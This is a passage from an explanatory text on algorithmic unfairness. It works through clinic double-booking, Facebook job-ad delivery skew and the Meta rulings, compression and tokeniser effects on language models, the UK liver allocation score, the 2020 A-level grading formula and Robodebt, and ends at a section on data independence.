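| Slot | Chance of attending | Average wait for a patient who comes |
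|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 90% | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 (two patients) | 60% each | 9 minutes each |
| 10:00 | 60% | 10.8 minutes |
| 10:30 | 90% | 6.5 minutes |

When two patients with a 60% chance of attending are both booked for 9:30, one who comes waits 30 minutes if the other also comes and is seen first. That makes the average wait 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes, and the delay can carry over into later slots. Patients with a 60% chance of attending wait 9.6 minutes on average when they come, while the two more reliable patients wait 3.2 minutes. If the clinic double-booked the two reliable patients at 9:30 instead, the total expected wait would rise from 23 minutes to 48, and idle time and overtime would also rise. The cheaper timetable puts most of the waiting on patients who attend but resemble those who don't.

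In the United States, Black patients have missed more appointments on average than other patients. In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) link this to poverty, which makes it harder to arrive on time or at all. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic with this pattern and found that state-of-the-art scheduling makes the Black patients in the clinic's data wait about 30% longer than the others.

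The model predicts who will attend, which is what the clinic wants to know. The choice of target is therefore not the source of the bias here, whereas it was for the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues separate the prediction from the optimiser and compare four changes, two to each part.

| Change | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
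|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance | None | 14% |
| Predict without social and economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

The first two changes narrow the gap by making the predictions worse, so the clinic loses some of the benefit of predicting. A patient's record of past absences also still carries information about race. The third change keeps the predictions and applies the idea behind worst-group training to the timetable.

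The new objective probably loses so little time because attendance differs far more between individuals than between groups. If a Black patient and a white patient both have a 60% chance of coming, the clinic can swap their slots without losing any time, but the swap is an improvement only under the new objective.

A clinic that adopts this objective has to use patients' race, which some will reject on principle. Shanklin and colleagues note that US law has restricted such use in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care, and they think a ban is less likely for appointment scheduling than for diagnosis. The fourth row of the table shows that the version without race costs the clinic more and leaves a gap of 8%. Shanklin and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which patients who get poor service come less often and so look like worse risks the next time.

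Developers still build such schedulers. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes one that uses children's demographic history to choose whom to double-book. The scheduler scored 0.90 with all its features and 0.88 with only the best five, where guessing would score 0.5. A clinic could therefore drop most of the features while losing little accuracy, but it would still have to measure waiting times by group to see whether the gap had closed.

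### How an advertising auction works

Online platforms also allocate something scarce, the space on a user's screen. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe how Facebook fills it:

1. An advertiser submits text, a picture and a link, chooses an audience, sets a budget, and says whether it wants views, clicks or sales.
2. When someone in that audience opens a page with a free space, Facebook gathers all the adverts aimed at that person and bids on the advertisers' behalf.
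3. It gives each advert a total value, which combines the bid with predictions of how people in general will respond and how much this person will like it.
4. The advert with the highest total value appears on the screen.

The platform also spreads each budget over time and avoids showing people the same advertiser repeatedly. It does not publish the exact formula.

Even if an advertiser targets everyone, both bids and predictions can skew who sees the advert. Suppose an employer bids $1.00 per thousand views for any adult. The highest rival bid for a man is $0.60, $0.80, $1.20 or $1.40, with equal probability. Shops compete harder for women, so the highest rival bid for a woman is $0.80, $1.10, $1.30 or $1.50, also with equal probability. The employer wins half the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, two thirds of its audience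 are men. A bid above $1.50 would win every auction and reach both equally, but the campaign would cost more.

### Science careers and the price of women's attention

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small careers website to place a Facebook advert about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They aimed it at all adults in 191 countries. Men saw it 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often.

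Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167% compared with 0.131%, so Facebook could not have learned from this campaign that women weren't interested. There was no shortage of women to show it to, since they were at least as active on Facebook as men. The researchers found no consistent link between the gap in who saw the advert and national measures of women's education, work and equality.

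They then collected the bids that Facebook suggested for each group. The average was 45 cents a click. Bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the difference mostly between the ages of 25 and 44. In an online retailer's records, women were more likely than men to put something in their basket after clicking on an advert. This suggests that bids are higher for women because shops can afford to pay more to reach them.

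The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The website paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents, as one would expect if it set one maximum bid and lost the more expensive auctions. But Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see the auctions, and they call their evidence suggestive. Price can't explain every such gap. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) advertised to high-school pupils on social media, and girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although both cost the same to reach.

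If the suggested bids reflect real prices, fairness would add little to the cost of the campaign. A man's click would cost 42.5 cents and a woman's 47.5 cents, so a campaign with clicks split evenly between men and women would cost 6% more per click than one that reaches only men. The premium looked much larger on Instagram, at $1.74 per click for women against $0.95 for men, but the figure for women comes from only about four clicks.

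Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious way to divide a campaign evenly between women and men, which is to run a separate campaign for each. Facebook rejected the adverts because its rules against discrimination stop employers from targeting one sex. A rule that prevents deliberate exclusion therefore also stopped an advertiser from correcting accidental exclusion. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms offer to equalise delivery themselves.

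### Skew from the platform's predictions

Ali and colleagues separated the effect of price from the effect of prediction. To test the effect of price, they ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and less than 45% with the largest, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

To test the effect of prediction, researchers ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all faced the same competition. A bodybuilding advert reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and a cosmetics advert reached one that was more than 90% women. The picture had the largest effect. Without one, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding advert and 40% men for the cosmetics advert.

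The skew appeared as soon as the adverts started running, before many people could have responded. To find the cause, the team made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Across the United States, adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached a larger share of men than those with stereotypically female ones. Facebook was therefore probably classifying pictures automatically and predicting who would like them.

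The team then advertised eleven kinds of job, choosing clicks as the goal. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the team uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred race from the region where an advert appeared. The audience for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The researchers point out that their results describe only their own adverts, not job adverts in general.

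Predicting interest has benefits. In the same study, an advert for the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. Few people lose much from missing a list of albums, but someone who never sees a job advert can't apply, even if their interests differ from those of most people in their group.

Showing an advert equally to men and women reduces clicks if the predictions are right. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women click on an advert for mechanics. A thousand views would bring 20 clicks if all the viewers were men and 15 if half were women. An employer that wants the best applicants, rather than the most clicks, may not mind the difference. But if women are as interested as men, as they were in the science-careers test, showing them the advert doesn't reduce clicks.

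### Rulings against Meta

European equality bodies have begun to treat such skew as discrimination. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed women job ads for "typically female professions" (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case against the Irish arm of Meta, Facebook's owner.

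Their evidence came from tests much like those of Ali and colleagues. Berty Bannor, a legal specialist at Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the tests in Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. It reported to British regulators that men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

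Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' law firm, summarises the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage, and Meta failed to rebut it. The Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. This places the duty on the platform, which can adjust delivery, rather than on advertisers, whom Facebook may block from doing so.

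France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it would do, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither body is a court, so these decisions don't settle how judges would apply discrimination law to an advertising auction.

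### Removing and rounding a network's weights

Efficiency in computing raises a different problem, because the people who lose may not cost more to serve at all. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, too much for an ordinary laptop or phone. Engineers have two common ways to shrink it:

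- Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually those closest to zero already, so that the computer can skip them.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, weights of 0.31 and 0.36 both become 0.33. The 70-billion-weight model then fits into 35 gigabytes.

Compression changes a network's output slightly. Suppose a network labels a photograph "blond" if its score is above zero, and compression moves each score by up to 0.1. Photographs of a common kind tend to score far from zero and keep their labels. Photographs of a rare kind are more likely to score close to zero because the network saw few examples of them, so some of their labels flip. If 2% of photographs are of the rare kind and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 60%, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A team that checks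 only the average would conclude that compression had almost no effect on accuracy.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found that pruning and quantisation hardly changed overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of examples. On those examples, compression amplified bias that the network already had. Pruning most harmed performance on under-represented features. Hooker later used this pattern to argue that bias is not only a data problem. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) also concludes that pruning affects accuracy unequally.

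Hooker and colleagues propose an audit in which a team finds the cases that compression harms most and sends them to an expert in the subject, who then has far fewer cases to check than the whole dataset contains. Nobody needs to know in advance which groups are at risk.

The harm also depends on how engineers prune. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that image models can lose up to 90% of their weights without exaggerating the associations in their training data. The researchers chose which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole network, then trained the network further. On this evidence, a team can often keep a small model and avoid adding bias by training it for longer. To avoid added bias when pruning beyond 90%, the team may have to keep more of the weights.

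### Quantised models in many languages

For language models, the people at risk may be those who write in less common languages. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested four multilingual models, with 8 to 103 billion weights, in up to 23 languages. Quantisation affected some languages more than others. Automatic scores greatly underestimated the damage, so a team relying on them could release a model without noticing that it had become worse. However, one 35-billion-weight model improved by an average of 1.3% across tasks when the researchers stored its weights and intermediate results in eight bits.

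The text that engineers use to guide the rounding could also favour some languages over others. Some methods run sample text through the model, use an importance matrix to record which weights matter most, and round those weights more precisely. If the sample is in English, a weight that matters only for Norwegian could look unimportant. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) examined this for k-quantisation, a method that people often use to run models on their own computers, and found that English-guided rounding did not disproportionately harm other languages.

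The two results are compatible because they concern different methods and models. But a finding of no harm depends on the reliability of the test, and the 2024 study gives a reason to have native speakers read the answers as well. Where rounding makes answers worse in a language, the simplest remedy is to round less. Using eight bits per weight instead of four would double the 70-billion-weight model's memory from 35 to 70 gigabytes, which would exclude people with cheaper computers, who may include many speakers of the language the change is meant to help.

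### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

A language model doesn't read letters or words directly. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, the units in which computers store text. Engineers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, often with byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with a vocabulary that contains only single bytes.
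2. In a large sample of text, count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merge that pair wherever it occurs in the sample.
4. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

The tokeniser adds each new token by merging the pair that shortens the sample most. If most of the sample is English, most of the merges go to English, and a common English word ends up as one token while an equally common Hindi word may need several. Hindi text also starts out longer in bytes, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi one. Training the model on more Hindi afterwards doesn't change how the tokeniser splits the text.

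Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language. Companies usually charge by the token, so at $10 per million tokens the passage costs 1 cent in English and 2.5 cents in the other language. Models also write one token at a time, so at 100 tokens per second the passage takes 10 seconds to write in English and 25 in the other language. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A limit of 100,000 leaves room for 100 such passages in English but 40 in the other language, so the longest document users can ask about is shorter in that language.

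In 2023, Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text can produce very different numbers of tokens in different languages, as *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) recounts. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) examined how this affects the prices of commercial models. Earlier work had found unfair costs for Japanese compared with English. This study added 21 languages to the comparison and found that the problem was widespread.

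Some languages still need more tokens than English to express the same content. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) examines this problem for French and regional languages in the tokenisers of 2026, so the subject is no longer limited to languages with little text online. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* audits explanations of programming errors, where a high token count can make learning more expensive. These explanations mix ordinary language with code and English error names. If an answer in English has 200 tokens of code and 300 of explanation, and the explanation needs 2.5 times as many tokens in another language, the total rises from 500 to 950 tokens, or 1.9 times as many. An average taken from news articles would therefore be a poor guide to what a student pays.

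*TokEval* (2026) lets developers check a tokeniser before they build a model on it. The suite covers 31 languages in 11 scripts and reports fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for each language. It also calculates a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same text, and about 0.17 if three languages need 100, 100 and 200. The researchers used the suite's methods while developing the tokeniser for Apertus 2, an open language model. They caution that the suite measures only token costs, so a model could write one language badly even if its token count equals that of another.

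One remedy is a tokeniser for a particular language, such as the French prototype in *The Invisible Language Tax*. Another is to change the objective for all languages at once, as *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes. Ordinary byte-pair encoding in effect minimises the average length of tokenised text, which gives little weight to small groups of text, just as average accuracy gives little weight to small groups of people. A fairer rule could add each new token for the language that currently needs the most tokens to express the same content.

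An invented example shows the drawback of such a rule. A sample has 9,000 English sentences of 20 tokens each and 1,000 Hindi sentences of 60 tokens each, and the vocabulary has room for one more batch of entries. Giving the batch to English would shorten each English sentence by one token and save 9,000 tokens in total, while giving it to Hindi would shorten each Hindi sentence by six tokens and save 6,000.

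| New entries go to | English sentence | Hindi sentence | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 tokens | 60 tokens | 231,000 tokens |
| Hindi | 20 tokens | 54 tokens | 234,000 tokens |

The fairer choice makes the whole sample 1.3% longer. It raises what English users pay by about 5% and lowers what Hindi users pay by 10%. A larger vocabulary would avoid the conflict, but the model needs a list of numbers for every token, so at 4,000 numbers per token, 100,000 extra tokens add 400 million weights.

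Replacing the tokeniser of a finished model is harder, because the model was trained on the old tokens and needs further training to use new ones. A company could change its prices sooner, for instance by charging the same for a translated passage as for the English original. That would remove the extra charge for users of other languages, but their answers would still take longer to arrive and their documents would still reach the model's length limit earlier.

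## Assuming a fixed time horizon or a typical person

Every prediction covers some period. If the extra-care programme predicts hospital admissions over the next year, a patient whose health will collapse in month thirteen gets the same score as one who will stay well. Designers also have to fill gaps in what they know about people, often by assuming that a person is close to average. These assumptions can do great harm to people who don't fit them, though they do little to those who do.

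### How the UK chooses who gets a liver

Since March 2018 a computer has ranked most adults in the UK who need a liver transplant. The ranking applies to livers from donors who die of a brain injury, about half of those donated. Local transplant centres still decide who gets the rest. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

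The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered three goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first, and ranking by utility puts first those who will live longest after a transplant. The NHS chose a third goal, benefit, which is the difference a transplant makes:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both numbers cover only the next five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826 days. The computer calculates a score for each compatible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

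The predictions come from four statistical models, described in *Responsiveness Verification* (2025). Two predict survival with and without a transplant for patients who have liver cancer, and two do the same for everyone else. All are Cox models, which start from a survival curve for a typical patient and adjust it for each person:

S(t) = S₀(t)^k

Here S₀(t) is the typical patient's chance of being alive at time t, and k is the person's relative risk, calculated from age, blood tests and other facts. If the typical patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, someone with twice the risk has a chance of 0.8² = 64%. The formula assumes that a person's relative risk stays the same throughout the five years.

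### What the five-year limit hides

The effect on younger patients is visible in the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. The table gives the median prediction for each age group.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
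| Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The scores don't exactly match the difference between the first two rows, though they are close, because each figure is a separate median. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, a measure of how ill patients with liver disease are, based on blood tests, but the typical older patient scored almost twice as high as the typical younger one. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

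Nearly all of the gap comes from the second row. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because most patients in both groups live through most of the five years and the models count nothing after that. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant, although its designers presented survival after the transplant as the main reason for using it.

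Two invented patients show what the limit leaves out.

| | 65-year-old | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Years alive with a transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Total gain | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| Gain within five years | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Over their whole lives, the younger patient would gain almost three times as many years from a transplant as the older patient. If only the first five years count, the older patient gains more. No improvement in the younger patient's prospects after the transplant could change that, because someone who would live 2.4 years without one can gain at most 2.6 years within the five-year limit.

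A somewhat longer limit wouldn't reverse the order. With a ten-year limit, the older patient would gain 9.3 years and the younger one 7.6. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit passes 13.7 years. Real survival data also suggest a smaller advantage for the young than the invented example does. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who didn't. The average gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69, and 3.7 at 70 or over. These averages also leave out survival beyond a limit, though that limit is more than 12 years. On these figures, a longer limit would remove most of the advantage that people in their sixties have over people in their thirties and forties, but it would not put the youngest adults first.

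A short horizon doesn't disadvantage the young in every system. The US liver score predicts death within only 90 days, as *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) describes, yet the US programme doesn't favour older patients. Its score measures only need, using sex and laboratory results, so equally ill patients get the same priority whatever their ages. The UK score uses age to predict who will survive the five years without a transplant, and gives those patients lower priority.

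US lung allocation had a time limit closer to the British kind. *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies* (2018) gives the formula in use at the time, which took the number of days a patient was expected to live in the first year after a transplant and subtracted twice the number they were expected to live during a year on the waiting list. Critics said it missed the long-term benefit of a transplant, and five-year survival fell slightly after it came into use.

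### Why the designers chose five years

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would underestimate how much younger people gain, and that someone who dies younger loses more years of life. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose five years because their data didn't cover a longer period.

Data on survival without a transplant cover an even shorter period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on updating the models, reports that few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left the list for another reason. The team therefore used other registries to estimate a plausible survival curve for the typical patient. Each person's prediction is an adjusted version of that curve, so the estimated part matters most for people who would probably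 live longer than two years without a transplant, who are more often young.

Estimates of risk can also be biased when people leave the list early. Suppose 100 people join the list, and the 20 sickest receive transplants almost at once. If eight of the other 80 die within a year, a calculation based only on those 80 puts the risk of dying without a transplant at 10%. But if 12 of the 20 would also have died without their transplants, the true risk was 20%. The original models corrected for this by giving extra weight to waiting patients who resembled those who had received transplants. This correction relies on the records, so it misses any unrecorded reason doctors had for considering a patient urgent.

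Designers also had to decide which joining year to assume for new patients, because survival on the list varied with the year people joined it. The original models treated anyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. The working group found that this choice greatly changed the predictions. It decided that new patients should instead be treated as part of the most recent group, who had joined between 2013 and 2016.

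### When cancer appeared to prolong life

The clearest error concerned patients with liver cancer, who rarely received offers through the score in its first three years. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill. To find the cause, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records. The patients' scores fell because the model predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant.

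Doctors would not expect a tumour to have that effect. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it arose because separate models covered patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. In the records used for the original models, the cancer patients were older, not younger, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers worked better. Their median level of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 against 57, and 4% of them were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17% of the others. Adding cancer to a patient's record therefore switched the calculation to a model based on people whose livers were mostly still working.

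Giving cancer patients lower priority as a group can be reasonable. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that patients without liver cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant, because their livers were in worse condition. But that doesn't justify giving a patient with cancer a lower score than a patient without it whose liver is failing just as badly.

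NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. In April 2025 a group of patient charities was still asking whether the change had worked.

### The case for the score

The scheme's developers report that it met its aims. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates also became more equal across age groups as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones.

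It's hard to credit the formula with all of this, because the same reform replaced regional offers with a national list. The official figures since then are also less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later years include the pandemic, when the NHS suspended the scheme for more than three months.

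A better argument for putting people with little time first is that the others may get another chance. If one liver is available today and another in a year, giving the first to the 65-year-old and the second to the 30-year-old could save both. Reversing the order would probably save only one. This works if the younger patient's turn comes. But if new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, someone who can survive for two years may wait until the disease has done lasting damage.

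Waiting times suggest that this risk is real. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. That difference has since roughly quadrupled to 156 days, although the headline implies that the wait itself quadrupled. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients' health declines as they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

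In the Edinburgh figures, some younger patients with very severe disease reached high scores, but they had to be much sicker than older patients to do so. This suggests that one liver specialist went too far in telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

The score also does not count relief from suffering. Patients told the charities about constant itching, repeated infections and years without work. A patient with these problems who is likely to survive five years without a transplant would gain little from one, as the score measures benefit.

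### The official review

The NHS began a formal review of the scheme in 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the NHS to reconsider the weight given to age, count years of life beyond the fifth, include quality of life and publish a clear explanation of the calculation. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

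A draft of the review accepted much of this. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft from September 2025, lists recommendations that the new scheme should:

- stop using age as an unadjusted variable
- base priority on need, with measures that could include quality of life
- let patients appeal against their priority
- provide a tool for calculating scores.

Ranking by need would avoid the five-year limit on benefits after a transplant, but it would bring back the risk that livers go to people too sick to live long with them. If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, removing age from the score will cause it to miss some of the most urgent cases. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to gather better data or add a constraint on recipients' ages.

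The review committee had finished its work by December 2025, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter about the cancer error. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that in November statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. Patients have reason to watch for delays, since PSC Support notes that some earlier changes had still not been made more than five years after the liver advisers agreed to them. Until a new scheme is running, PSC Support wants local centres to keep control of the other half of donated livers, which doctors have used to help some of the patients who wait longest.

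### England's A-level grades in 2020

The liver models learned from the survival of individual patients, but England's exam regulator, Ofqual, relied largely on other people's results to grade pupils in 2020. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so Ofqual based grades largely on how earlier pupils at each school had done. It used a statistical formula, not a trained AI system, but a trained model can make the same kind of assumption.

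Teachers sent Ofqual the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, together with a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual ignored the teachers' grades. It first worked out what share of the class should get each grade:

share = C + r · (q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years, usually 2017 to 2019. The rest corrects for a stronger or weaker year. Ofqual used national patterns to predict, from exams taken at about 16, what share of this year's pupils would get the grade (q) and what share of the earlier pupils would have done so (p). It multiplied the correction by r, the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results it could find.

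Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking chemistry and nobody has achieved an A*, the top grade, in three years. This year's pupils did slightly better at 16, so q is 10% and p is 8%, and Ofqual can match three quarters of them to their earlier results. The predicted share of pupils getting an A* is 0 + 0.75 × (10% − 8%) = 1.5%, or 0.3 of a pupil. The best chemist is therefore unlikely to get an A*, however good she is. If 10% of earlier pupils failed and the correction for that grade is zero, the two lowest-ranked pupils fail, even if their teacher expected everyone to pass. Ofqual then converted the rankings into marks and adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change results near a boundary.

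The formula assumed that a school's results in a subject change little from year to year, except as pupils' earlier grades would predict. This is often roughly true of a school as a whole. It's least true of schools that are improving quickly, and it's almost no help in predicting the grade of an exceptional pupil at a school with weak results.

Ofqual recognised that past results are a poor guide when classes are very small. A school with four pupils a year in a subject has only 12 results from three years, and one unusual pupil can change the pattern. So Ofqual used teachers' grades for classes of up to about five pupils, and a mixture of the two methods for classes of about five to 15.

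That made statistical sense, but teachers graded generously. Their grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries in England, compared with about 25% in 2019. Only pupils in small classes kept this advantage, and small classes are more common in private schools and in less popular subjects. When Ofqual released the results on 13 August, the share of entries with an A or A* had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large classes.

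Overall, the formula lowered 39% of teachers' grades and raised about 2%. Compared with teachers' grades, it reduced the share of pupils with at least a C by 10.4 percentage points among the poorest third and 8.3 points among the richest third. Part of this difference may come from how generous the teachers had been, so it's weaker evidence of unfairness than the exemption for small classes.

By Ofqual's main measure, the national distribution of grades, the formula worked fairly well. About 28% of entries received an A or A*, close to the figure for 2019. But a plausible national total doesn't mean that the right pupils got the grades, and more exam history could not have shown how an individual would have performed in an exam that never took place. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep the higher of their calculated grade and their teacher's grade, which protected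 individuals but also caused a large rise in top grades.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a simpler assumption, that people earn money evenly through the year. It used fixed rules to compare what people had told the benefits agency with what their employers had told the tax office, and, like Ofqual's formula, it was not trained AI.

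Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for the year or for a period of employment. When the two sources disagreed and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights. The agency had averaged income this way before, but Robodebt did so on a far larger scale and with much less checking by staff.

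Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and nothing for the other 13, a total of A$26,000. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
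|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |

She received A$7,800, so the system claims that she owes A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The same calculation would be correct for someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The errors therefore fell on people with irregular incomes, such as casual and seasonal workers, students with holiday jobs and anyone who found work partway through the year.

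Averaging would fail here even if the system gave her credit for the fortnights when she didn't claim. It would calculate that she was due A$200 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, which is A$2,600 less than she was actually due. The shortfall arises because benefits can't fall below zero. Earning A$2,000 in one fortnight cancels only A$600 of benefit, while spreading the same income over two fortnights cancels A$800.

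The annual income figures could be accurate, so cleaner tax data would not have helped. The system needed data on when people had earned the money, and they were asked to prove this, sometimes with payslips several years old. As in the IRS's audits by letter, people who didn't reply could lose by default.

The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that it had no proper legal basis for a debt calculated this way, and in 2020 it announced refunds. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the wrongly claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

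In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice before the scheme began that averaging would require a change in the law, but that their proposal to Cabinet did not mention this. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. By the commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it brought in.

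The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In September 2025, after the claimants used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

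## Treating data points as independent

Robodebt treated all the fortnights in a person's year as alike. Most machine-learning methods similarly assume that their records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same population and gives no information about the others. This is true of coin tosses but not of ten blood tests from one patient, where the first nine results allow a good guess at the tenth.

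When data points are independent, random errors average out. If a single record is typically off by s, the average of n records is off by about s/√n, so a hundred times as many records make the average ten times as accurate. Test scores also give a fair estimate of how the model will perform on future patients, because the records held out of training are as new to the model as those patients will be.

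When data points are wrongly assumed to be independent, some groups can be harmed more than others. A group's records may come from only a few people, its members may have poorer contacts, or the system's earlier decisions may have sent more police to its streets. Decisions can also depend on one another, as when many employers buy the same hiring software. The judgements of people who rate a language model's answers can be dependent in this way too.

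### How many people are behind the records

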